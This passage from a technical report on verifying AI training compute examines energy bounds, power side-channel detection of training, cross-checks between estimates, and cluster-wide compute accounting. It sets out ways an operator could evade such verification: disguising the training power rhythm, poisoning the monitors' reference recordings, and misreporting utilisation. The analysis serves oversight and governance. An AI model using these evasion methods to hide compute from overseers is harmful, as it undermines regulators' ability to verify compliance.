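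| Restriction on the type of undeclared work | It takes at least 2.53 pJ per operation, like the language-model layers they tested | 0.071 |
| Narrower range of overhead | The chip was in use throughout, with its data loaded | 0.059 |

Re-execution helps because the verifier can measure the energy of the declared work instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The verifier's chips will differ slightly from the operator's, so the researchers allow a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation. This assumption is reasonable for identical chips, since measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, as it might be between chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

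**The verifier must be able to observe the clock frequency of the operator's chips, and no deployed method makes this possible.** If the frequency is unknown, the operator could have run the declared work at a different voltage from the one in the verifier's test. The energy per operation could then differ by a factor of about 1.5, and β would stay near 1 even after re-execution. Ordinary monitoring software reports clock frequencies, but the operator controls it. The researchers suggest that chips could provide signed clock readings, the facility could lock the clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could detect the frequency. Until one of these works in practice, the figures of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059 describe only a possible future system.

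The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the operator wants useful computation, not from an additional measurement at the site. The lowest energy per operation, 0.51 pJ, comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, converted most of its arithmetic to INT8 and ran it on real text. In two versions of this test, each added operation took 2.54 and 3.21 pJ, so the same spare energy supports only about a fifth as many operations. They don't claim that all useful computation takes this much energy, and an operator with a more efficient method could hide more.

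In the last step, the researchers exclude idle readings from a chip that had no program or data loaded, which narrows the range of overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 W. Uncertainty about the overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059. A trusted direct measurement of the overhead would reduce the worst case to about 0.030.

The verifier could also assume that undeclared training would use FP16. The worst case would then be 0.66 before re-execution and 0.23 after it. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable because they don't think anyone could train a frontier model from scratch in INT8. The assumption would be less safe on newer chips, where developers also train in the faster FP8 format.

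All these figures come from one GPU model in one computing cluster. The researchers were not allowed to lock the chip's clock speed, so they did not measure the effect of voltage. A wider range of voltages would probably raise the bound. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, which they trusted for a laboratory measurement, whereas a real verifier would use an external meter.

The single-chip results give no bound for a whole facility, because the operator can divide the declared work among thousands of chips however it likes, and each chip has its own utilisation and spare time. As a rough illustration, suppose the results applied equally to every chip in a group of 10,000 A100s, which nobody has shown. In 90 days, the group's FP16 capacity would be about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The demonstrated fraction of 0.41 would amount to about 10^25 undeclared operations, equal to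 the EU threshold, while 0.059 would amount to 1.4 × 10^24.

### From the chip to the server

An external meter measures whole servers, with their fans, memory and ordinary processors. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s and a rated power of 10.2 kW:

| Activity | Median power |
|---|---|
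| Idle | 1.86 kW |
| Training an image classifier in small batches | 4.68 kW |
| Training the same classifier in large batches | 6.26 kW |
| Training a language model with 13 billion parameters | 7.92 kW |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.43 kW |

Even the stress test used only about 8.4 kW, 18% less than the rated power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined these measurements with results from a commercial provider that trained models on up to 64 such servers. The most demanding jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rated power.

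This affects anyone who estimates the number of working chips from electricity use. Newkirk and colleagues consider a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers that trains a model for 90 days. They estimate that each server would draw 7.3 kW and that the site would use 49 GWh, compared with 68 GWh at rated power. A verifier who saw 49 GWh on the meter and assumed rated power would infer only about 1,800 servers. The verifier would therefore underestimate the compute by 28%, which would favour the operator.

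Newkirk and colleagues also built a statistical model that predicts a server's power from the number of operations in each training step. Its energy predictions were off by about 11% on average, compared with 27% for estimates based on the chips' rated power and 37% for estimates based on the server's rated power. The error was 5.4% on four jobs they had not used to build the model.

The model is much less useful for estimating operations from power, because power changes only slowly with the number of operations per step and also depends on other things. In two fine-tuning runs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each server performed the same number of operations per step in both runs, yet average power was 5.91 kW in one and 7.73 kW in the other. A verifier who calculated the operations from the power would get very different answers for the two runs.

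The energy for a whole job can vary even more. Latif and colleagues trained their image classifier for 200 passes through the data in both tests, which requires about the same arithmetic. Training used 123 kWh with small batches and 30 kWh with large ones. The chips were much less busy with small batches, so the job took five times as long. The server's idle power over the extra time accounts for about 40 kWh of the difference, leaving more than 50 kWh unexplained.

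An efficient operator would avoid such waste, and language-model training keeps chips busier, but its energy use still varies. In the data that Newkirk and colleagues used, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model to the same standard with the same batch size took 3.39 kWh on one server and 5.43 kWh on eight. These were short runs, so startup may account for part of the difference.

Higher energy use can also reflect more arithmetic. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2 70B took more energy on larger groups of servers. But the larger groups also made more passes through the training data, so the increase isn't a measure of wasted energy.

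### What a meter for the whole site adds

The further a meter is from the chips, the more other equipment's energy use it measures. Newkirk and colleagues assume a PUE (site power ÷ computing power) of 1.1 for their hypothetical cluster, and another 10% for losses in power conversion. The servers alone would use about 39 of the site's 49 GWh. The paper's definition of PUE already includes losses in power distribution, so a verifier has to check that the two corrections don't count the same losses twice.

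The energy used for cooling also varies with the weather and the design of the site. If a verifier knows only that the PUE is between 1.08 and 1.3, a site total of 100 GWh implies that the computing equipment used between 77 and 93 GWh. This uncertainty adds to the uncertainty about energy per operation.

Some of a cluster's power goes to equipment other than the AI chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a plan for a cluster of about 83,000 GB200 chips that allows about 8% for the network, 10% for supporting servers and 3% for liquid-cooling units. The planners also chose to run each chip at 960 W, 80% of its rated power. They calculated that this would give about 11% more computing throughput than running fewer chips at full power within the same power budget. An operator could therefore perform about 11% more operations with the same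 electricity by lowering each chip's power limit and installing more chips.

Some electricity does no useful work. When thousands of chips start and stop together, their combined power use can change faster than the grid can easily handle. NVIDIA has added features to its GB300 systems that smooth these changes, including one called "GPU burn" that uses power to fill in the dips. GPU burn widens the range of energy use that is consistent with honest training. Unless the verifier knows how much energy the feature used, an operator could attribute the electricity for undeclared work to smoothing.

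Random meter errors mostly cancel out over weeks of readings, which is why Kimpson and colleagues leave them out of their model. A calibration error doesn't cancel out, so a meter that reads 2% too low will make the total for the run 2% too low. According to measurements that Kimpson and colleagues cite, the power sensor on an A100 chip updates its reading about every 100 milliseconds but averages only 25 milliseconds of each interval, so it can miss short changes in power.

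An error that is small for a whole server can be large compared with the overhead of one chip. A 5% error in the power of an eight-chip, 8 kW server leaves 50 W per chip unexplained, which is more than the whole 41.2 W range of overhead in the A100 tests. Adding 50 W to the most favourable case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated would raise the bound from 0.059 to about 0.12, even if every other condition held.

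## Can physical signals show that the work was training?

A site's electricity total covers every job its chips ran. The same chips can train one model and then serve another (run a finished model to answer users' requests). Serving doesn't count toward training compute, so a verifier who starts from energy or chip-hours has to work out which hours went to training.

Suppose 4,000 H100s are busy for 90 days. At 40% of their peak BF16 rate, they perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold. If they spend 30 of those days serving a model at the same rate, training accounts for only about 0.8 × 10^25 operations, and the run is below the threshold.

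### The rhythm of a training run

In most large runs, each chip processes its share of the batch and then exchanges gradients with the others. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second, computation takes up 55–80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

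Serving has no such rhythm. As Scher and Thiergart point out, the chips don't have to share gradients, so different batches of requests can run independently. Requests also arrive and finish at irregular times, so the power fluctuates irregularly.

The rhythm is much stronger in a large cluster than on one chip because the chips' power draws rise and fall together, so their fluctuations add up instead of partly cancelling as independent ones would. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed the power draw of a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, by only a few watts out of about 370 W. During the training of Llama 3.1 405B, thousands of chips changing activity together caused power swings of tens of megawatts. Scher and Thiergart thought that an operator could probably disguise such swings with only a small loss of performance.

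### Recognising training on a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and read it 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training and serving 17 language models and running 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting. They described each recording by 30 features, most of which measure how the current's fluctuations are spread across frequencies. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether it was training.

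The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update at the end of each step, when power briefly dips because the speed of the chip's memory limits the update. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings per second, so the very fast probe was unnecessary.

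All the recordings came from one GPU, and the serving recordings covered only reading prompts, not writing answers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later tested two published versions of the classifier on new workloads on the same type of GPU. One version missed a disguised training run completely, while the other caught it but also labelled all prompt reading as training. A verifier therefore can't expect 97% accuracy on workloads that differ from the original recordings.

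*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used no extra equipment. Nvidia chips already report their power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic, and the study collected nine such readings once a second. Sampling at that rate is too slow to follow a one-second rhythm, so the classifier relied on slower patterns, such as changes in memory use over time.

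The dataset contained 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Using 30-second windows, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly labelled 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.1% of other work as training. After learning from eight types of GPU, it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth.

### Following the rhythm from a facility meter

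A meter at the entrance to a data centre measures the combined power of all the chips, and the rhythm that would indicate training doesn't stay constant. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours, and a test that looks for a fixed frequency will then miss the signal.

Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a drifting tone. Their version divides five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. Within each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates in 23 narrow frequency bands, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. Each band's contrast, L, is the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.

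The method then looks for a path that passes through one band in each frame. The path earns the contrast of every band it visits and pays one point for each band it moves up or down between frames. The score is

V = highest possible value of (sum of L − number of bands moved) ÷ 36

For example, suppose the path's current band has a contrast of 0.5 in the next frame and the neighbouring band has a contrast of 2. Moving gains 1.5 points and incurs a penalty of 1, so on that frame alone the path should move. If the stronger band were two bands away, the penalty would be 2, more than the gain, and the path should stay. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

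A drifting rhythm scores high because the path can follow it. Serving also produces strong fluctuations, but they jump between bands too quickly for any path to follow. In one example, serving scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. The researchers set this threshold so that 1% of the five-minute windows without a large training run would cause a false alarm.

They tested the tracker on simulated power data. In each simulation, either one large training run or serving accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, alongside eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. The tracker detected at least 96% of the large runs at every level of drift tested in their rhythm. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with more drift.

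The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. It fell to 32% when the meter averaged each reading over a full second, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle then cancel out.

The verifier also combines evidence over a long run. For each five-minute window, it calculates p, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. It converts each p to 1 ÷ (2√p) and multiplies the results together. A window with p = 0.001 contributes a factor of about 16, while an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 contributes about 0.7. The verifier raises an alarm once the product passes 1,000, for which three windows with p = 0.001 would be enough. This threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at about 0.1% for the whole run.

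### How well does detection hold up against disguise?

All three teams also tested training that they had altered to avoid detection:

| Study | Kinds of disguise | Detection in the hardest case | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 4 | 48–88% of recordings, or at least 98% with an added test for the parameter update | 28–69% slower training across the four |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 20 | 43–87% | No overall figure |
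| Kimpson and colleagues | 8 | 27% of five-minute windows, but 87% of runs within a day | 93% more compute to reach the same loss |

The 43–87% in the second row is for opponents who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. For the other disguises, detection averaged 95.2% even when the classifier had no examples of the disguise being tested. With examples, it detected every kind. The verifier's main problem is therefore a disguise that nobody has anticipated, and operators have no reason to publish the disguises they invent.

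In the facility simulations, the tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings. It missed the hardest case in 13% of runs after a day, and the researchers expect that longer observation would not help with most of those. The 93% figure comes from training a model with only 30 million parameters, and it fell to 81% when they tuned the training settings to suit the disguise. Nobody knows whether the figure would be similar for a frontier model.

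If it were, it would far exceed the small loss of performance that Scher and Thiergart expected. It would also raise the total that the operator is trying to hide. A model that normally takes 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 1.16 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

### What else could produce or hide the rhythm?

The facility-meter results depend on how realistic the simulations are. The model of training has some support from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of serving and did not check it against real power data. They plan to repeat the study with a real cluster and an external meter.

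Ordinary equipment and software can produce a similar rhythm. Further simulations included five loads that train no model, among them a power controller and serving with regularly timed requests. Three classifiers labelled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. One load performed every step of training and then discarded the update. No power meter could distinguish it from real training, because the chips do the same work. A verifier could list the known rhythms of a facility's equipment in advance, but would need access to the site.

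Some real training may also fall outside the frequency range the tracker searches. At the speed Meta reported, 16,384 H100s took about six seconds per step to train Llama 3.1 405B with batches of 16 million tokens. If power falls once per step, the rhythm is about 0.17 cycles per second, well below the tracker's minimum of 0.3. Faster cycles within each step might still be visible, but the simulations don't include them. The verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. The five-second recordings from a single chip have a similar problem, since some would contain no parameter update.

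The power rhythm may be weak or absent if the chips don't all wait for one another. In a simulation of such asynchronous training, detection ranged from 47% to 100%, depending on the classifier. Equipment that data centres install to protect the grid from power swings could also smooth out the rhythm before it reaches the facility meter, in which case the verifier would need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

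### Looking for anything undeclared

A verifier can look for departures from the declared work instead of defining what training looks like. Kimpson recorded the electrical current of an H200 while it did its declared work, and built a monitor that flags anything different. Kimpson fitted the monitor only to idle periods and one small model serving requests. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But less than half an hour of that work was serving, so the results can't rule out several false alarms per hour on a busy chip.

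The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. Kimpson used some to train the monitor to recognize declared work and others to set the alarm threshold. When idle periods were missing from the first group but present in the second, the threshold rose so high that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. The verifier can check for this fault by running a known training job. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of that job, while the working one flagged all of it.

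An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. Undeclared work other than training set it off almost continuously. The method also requires a recording of every permitted workload, and Kimpson did not test how practical that would be for a company that serves many models.

### Where should the sensor go?

| Position | What it can distinguish | What the verifier has to trust |
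|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | The activity of each chip, including memory use and temperature | The chip, its firmware and the software that reports the readings |
| On the chip's supply cables | The activity of each chip, down to single parameter updates | The probe and its protection against tampering |
| At the server or rack | The combined activity of a group of chips and their supporting equipment | The meter, and that it covers every power cable |
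| At the facility entrance | The rhythm of the largest job, but not which chips are running it | The meter, and that there are no hidden cables or generators |

Readings from inside the chip contain the most information, but Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if future hardware protects the readings from tampering and signs them on the way to the verifier. An external probe avoids this problem but needs physical access to every chip the verifier wants to monitor. Baker and colleagues estimate that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but that measuring individual chips precisely might require thousands of devices and changes to the servers.

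The operator also has to trust the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and even the parameters of neural networks, so a company could reasonably fear that a fast probe would leak its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect the sensors and limit how much data can leave the site. A meter that reads the whole facility a few times a second would presumably reveal much less.

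Measuring power at more than one point makes disguise harder. On a desktop computer with one GPU, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used about 68–80 W. Under some disguises it used 180–230 W, which the wall meter recorded but the GPU's readings did not. Nobody has yet shown that this would work in a large data centre, where other equipment is constantly changing its power use.

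### Network traffic, magnetic fields and heat

The exchange of gradients should also be visible in the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that would record a random sample of this traffic, but they list both the taps and the analysis as unsolved problems. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which they attribute partly to traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. But none of their nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier can only have detected the indirect effects of that traffic. Scher and Thiergart warn that new methods of distributed training may make traffic patterns less useful.

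Magnetic and electrical signals reveal a lot about what a GPU is doing. In 2022, Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. In *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) identified the type of network on a GPU from the power at a computer's external ports. Other researchers have used magnetic signals to detect secret cryptocurrency mining. These experiments make it plausible that such sensors could detect training, but none tested whether they could distinguish training from serving.

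There is even less evidence about heat. Rahman and Tajdari included temperature among their nine readings but did not test it alone. Chips warm and cool gradually, so temperature is unlikely to show a one-second rhythm. Baker and colleagues would use heat and cooling equipment mainly as a rough check that no electricity has bypassed the meter.

### From detections to hours of training

To estimate compute, the verifier needs the number of training hours, not just proof that training took place. If the detector's error rates are known, a simple correction gives the share of time spent on training:

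training share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari report for ordinary work, a flagged share of 50% means training took up about 49% of the time.

The correction fails if the operator lowers the detection rate by an unknown amount. In the hardest facility simulation, the tracker caught most runs within a day but flagged only about 27% of the windows. A verifier that counted only flagged windows would record 60 days of training as about 16. Once the verifier has detected a run, it should therefore treat unflagged hours as possible training until other evidence rules that out.

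A facility meter may show when a run took place, but it can't show how many chips the run used or reliably show whether the rhythm it records comes from a prohibited run or a smaller, permitted one. Sensors on each chip would give chip-hours, although these may differ from the hours that count legally. Generating private synthetic data or answers for reinforcement learning counts toward the EU total, but it is the same kind of computation as serving users, so a training detector would probably miss it.

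Even a correct number of training hours leaves the operation count uncertain, by a factor of three if the MFU could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

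## What does a verifier learn by comparing the estimates?

The four kinds of estimate depend on different evidence, so a verifier can use one to test another.

| Method | What it measures | Kind of result | What the verifier must trust | What it can reveal | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting execution events | Operations the chips executed | Lower bound, or a point estimate if the records are complete | Chips, firmware, reporting software and completeness of the records | How busy the chips were and, from kernel traces, the sizes of the model's matrices | Yes, if the operator is honest |
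| Calculating from the declared plan | Operations the stated training requires | Point estimate for the declared work | The declaration, unless re-execution supports it | The model's design, amount of data and training methods | The calculation is, but secure re-execution for rival states is not |
| Multiplying chips by time | What the known chips could have done | Upper bound at full speed, or a point estimate at an assumed utilisation | The list of chips, their hours and their peak rate | Size of the cluster and length of the run | Yes |
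| Measuring physical signals | Energy used and its pattern over time | Range | The meter, its coverage and the assumed energy per operation | Little from a site meter, but possibly the model's design from a fast probe | Meters are, but not as a tight limit on hidden work |

The "yes" entries use data that already exist. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compute providers collect chip-hours, power draw and network use for commercial reasons. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed to need years of research before they could be used, although they thought inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology.

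Whether two figures contradict each other depends on whether each is a lower bound, an upper bound or an estimate of the total. If the captured events add up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the hardware limit is 0.9 × 10^25, at least one figure must be wrong. If the events add up to 0.4 × 10^25, the plan gives 0.9 × 10^25 and the hardware limit is 3 × 10^25, all three can be correct. But the event count and the hardware limit would also fit a run twice as large as the declared one, so the verifier has learned very little.

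### When does agreement count as evidence?

Two matching estimates support a declaration only if a false declaration would probably have made them differ. Suppose that honest operators' figures agree within a factor of two 95% of the time. If a dishonest operator writes both figures, it can make them agree every time, and a match tells the verifier nothing. Now suppose one figure comes from a meter the operator can't alter, and only 10% of false declarations would happen to fit it. A match is then 9.5 times as likely from an honest operator as from a dishonest one. A verifier who started out undecided could be about 90% confident that the declaration was honest. (These percentages are only for illustration, since nobody has measured them.)

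The published comparisons all concern developers with no known reason to falsify their figures. Epoch AI calculated the compute of a few models from both the architecture and the chip-time, and the results differed by a factor of at most 1.7. It advises doing both calculations as a sanity check. Erben and colleagues, citing related work from 2022, say that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some inputs. These results are good evidence that the methods work, but they don't show how often comparing the estimates would expose a lie.

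### How large a gap is suspicious?

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat it as evidence of non-compliance when a provider's two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. They would also let regulators ask for a detailed justification of each estimate.

A factor of ten is far too generous as the only test. Suppose an operator declares a plan of 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and the verifier has a separate estimate from the chips:

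| Largest gap the verifier accepts | Largest chip-based estimate that would pass |
|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Factor of 2 | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Factor of 10 | 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would easily pass the last test. In practice, a regulator with a chip-based estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would investigate whatever the gap, because that figure is above the threshold. The factor of ten is useful mainly for finding gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point.

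It makes sense to set a separate tolerance for each pair of methods, based on how far apart their estimates are on honest runs. On Nvidia's large jobs, estimates from hardware counters and training software differed by only about 2–12% on average. A factor-of-two gap between those sources would therefore be a strong reason to investigate, though a faulty formula could still be the cause. The same gap between a declared plan and a chip-hour estimate based on guessed utilisation would be unremarkable.

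Two estimates can match exactly and still be far from the true value if the operator chooses the utilisation figure. Suppose a run uses 1.98 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which takes about 13.9 million H100-hours in BF16. If the operator reports the true chip-hours but claims 20% utilisation, the hardware estimate falls to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator can then halve the declared training tokens to match. Both estimates are now under the EU threshold, and 20% is within the range that Erben and colleagues consider normal.

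### How one false input can affect two estimates

The match in that example may not even require a second lie. Developers usually calculate MFU from the speed at which they process tokens:

MFU = (6N × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate)

N is the number of active parameters. The hardware estimate multiplies this by the number of chips, the peak rate and the time:

C = chips × peak rate × time × MFU = 6N × tokens per second × time = 6ND

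D is the number of training tokens. The number of chips and their peak rate cancel out, which leaves the formula for the declared plan. The two estimates are then the same calculation, so they will agree even if N and D are false.

Suppose the earlier false claim that Llama 3.1 405B trained on 4 trillion tokens were instead paired with the true 30.84 million chip-hours. The plan would give about 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP. The MFU calculated from the false token count would be 8.9%, and a hardware estimate using that MFU would also be 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP.

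The implausible figure in this case is the MFU, so the verifier can learn more by checking whether the implied MFU is credible than by checking whether the totals agree. If the verifier ruled out any MFU below 20%, the chip-hours would imply at least 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier would reject the false claim. But some honestly reported runs fall below 20%, and reinforcement learning can lower MFU further, so an MFU below 20% is a reason to ask for counter readings rather than to reject the claim outright.

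Other pairs of estimates have less obvious inputs in common:

| Estimates compared | Input in common | What a false input does | A more independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and chip-hours, with MFU based on tokens | N and D | Changes both by the same factor | Utilisation from protected counters |
| Counters and energy | Number format | If the operator used FP8 but claims BF16, both estimates are probably too low | Re-execution of the declared code |
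| Chip-hours and counters | List of chips | Both leave out chips missing from the list | A meter for the whole site |
| On-chip counters and on-chip power readings | Firmware and reporting software | Someone who controls the software can change both | A meter outside the server |

The verifier needs at least one input that the operator can't adjust to fit the others, but the rest can come from the operator. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the declared compute with chip-hours inferred from energy use. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can request that documentation. A provider could easily falsify a figure from its own files, but a bill from the electricity company would be much harder to falsify.

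A rough calculation for Llama 3.1 405B suggests that such a bill could reveal an understated chip-hour count. Newkirk and colleagues estimated that a server with eight H100s draws about 7.3 kW during a large training run. At that rate, the run's 30.84 million chip-hours would take about 28 GWh, not counting cooling. If the operator claimed only 7.9 million chip-hours, those would account for at most 10 GWh, even with every server at its full rated power, and the operator would have to explain the other 18 GWh.

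### Accounting for the whole cluster

Compute accounting applies the same requirement to all of a cluster's work. Baker and colleagues define it as verifying how much AI compute an operator used and that the declared work accounts for a high fraction of that compute. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar process, in which the data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

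The verifier therefore doesn't have to find the hidden run or recognise what it looks like. It only has to establish that no sufficiently large amount of compute is missing. The largest share of the total that can safely remain unexplained is

unexplained share = prohibited amount ÷ total compute

At 40% utilisation in BF16, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.2% of that work. The share falls to 92% with 10,000 chips and 20% with 1,000. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the verifier could leave most of the work unexplained even for the largest of these clusters. Compute accounting is therefore hardest at the companies with the most chips, which are also the ones that matter most, particularly when the limit is low.

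Every permitted activity needs an entry, including serving users and work unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues suggest running a climate simulation on ordinary processors instead, developing a separate method to verify it, or letting inspectors see the code if it isn't sensitive.

Baker and colleagues propose counting the total active chip-hours with simple equipment. They would put electricity meters on the unit that distributes power to each server and protect them with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. The meters could take readings at random times, or so often that the operator couldn't practically slow the chips before each one. It is much harder to decide how many of those hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, and they give three ways to deal with this.

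### Assuming that the operator worked efficiently

The verifier can calculate how many chip-hours the declared work would need if the operator ran it well:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The verifier first has to confirm the declared operations, by re-execution or another method. It then assumes a high model FLOP utilization (MFU), so that an operator can't hide undeclared work by falsely claiming that its hardware ran inefficiently.

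This fails if the operator is more efficient than the verifier thinks possible. Suppose the verifier assumes 43% utilization, but a declared run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP actually achieves 50%. The run takes 21.3 million H100-hours, while the verifier expects it to take 24.8 million. The operator can use the other 3.5 million for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared computation without leaving any H100-hours unexplained.

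Assuming a higher percentage closes this gap but can leave honest operators with hours they can't explain. If the verifier assumes 43% and an honest operator achieves only 30%, the operator can explain only 70% of its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the figure on the best results from similar jobs or on a theoretical model of the cluster, and helping operators reach it. Between rival states, this help would amount to technology transfer, which a state might object to, though they think compensation could ease the objection. They also suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips to establish their peak rate, because a manufacturer in the operator's own country might understate it.

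### Limiting repeated operations

Alternatively, the verifier can estimate the total number of hardware operations from power and other measurements, then calculate how many the declared work explains:

hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts repeated operations, which model FLOP utilisation (MFU) leaves out. The ratio of HFU to MFU shows how many operations the chips may execute for each one the algorithm requires. It is 1 without recomputation and about 1.33 when the chips recompute all activations.

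An operator can hide other work by claiming recomputation it doesn't need. If it declares 3 × 10^25 model operations and the verifier allows 1.33 hardware operations for each one, it can explain 4 × 10^25 hardware operations. If the chips repeated nothing, 10^25 of those operations could belong to a hidden run as large as the EU threshold.

The safest rule would be to ban recomputation and set the ratio at 1, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would make training substantially less efficient. The ban would suit clusters that only serve models, because serving normally involves no recomputation. They also note that the ban is incompatible with using the first approach for training. That approach assumes that the operator has optimised its MFU, which may require recomputation.

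Estimating the total is the larger difficulty. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests on A100s, a power meter alone could not rule out undeclared work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity.

Baker and colleagues add that an operator could hide work when the same readings fit several kinds of work. Suppose one server's readings would fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another server's would fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually run 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. Each declaration would fit its server's readings, yet half of the work would be missing from the account. The verifier could prevent this by rejecting declared combinations of jobs and servers that an efficient operator wouldn't choose.

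### Matching physical signatures

The third approach compares the pattern of power or network traffic with the pattern expected from each declared job:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the signature of a verified job

The verifier doesn't have to assume an MFU, so it won't penalise an honest operator for slow training. But it has to know what the declared work should look like. Baker and colleagues suggest finding this out by running the work on similar hardware in a trusted cluster or by modelling it. They warn that an operator could finish the job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, then use the time saved for something else.

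If the verifier records the signatures on the operator's own chips, the operator may be able to corrupt them. Kimpson tested this with his H200 monitor by adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set its alarm threshold. This raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed a training job running alongside the serving. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test with a known training job.

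Recording the reference only once is also risky. In a smaller check, Kimpson found that a reference taken from about four minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same serving work on other days. He recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions.

These approaches can support one another. For example, an operator that discovers a faster training method might exceed the MFU the verifier assumed, but the new method could also change the power signature. If it did, the verifier would know to recheck its assumption.

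### The account for Llama 3.1 405B

We can apply the first approach to Llama using Meta's 30.84 million H100-hours and the peak BF16 rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The highest MFU that the Llama Team reported was 43%, which makes it a reasonable starting assumption:

(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 3,600 × 0.43) ≈ 24.8 million chip-hours

About 6 million chip-hours, a fifth of the total, remain unexplained. In that time, chips running at the same speed could perform 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU threshold. In FP8 they could perform twice as many.

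The result changes considerably with the inputs. The last two rows of the table below use the more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which includes attention.

| Declared operations | Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left | What the remaining hours could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 50% | 21.3 million | 9.5 million | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 43% | 24.8 million | 6.0 million | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
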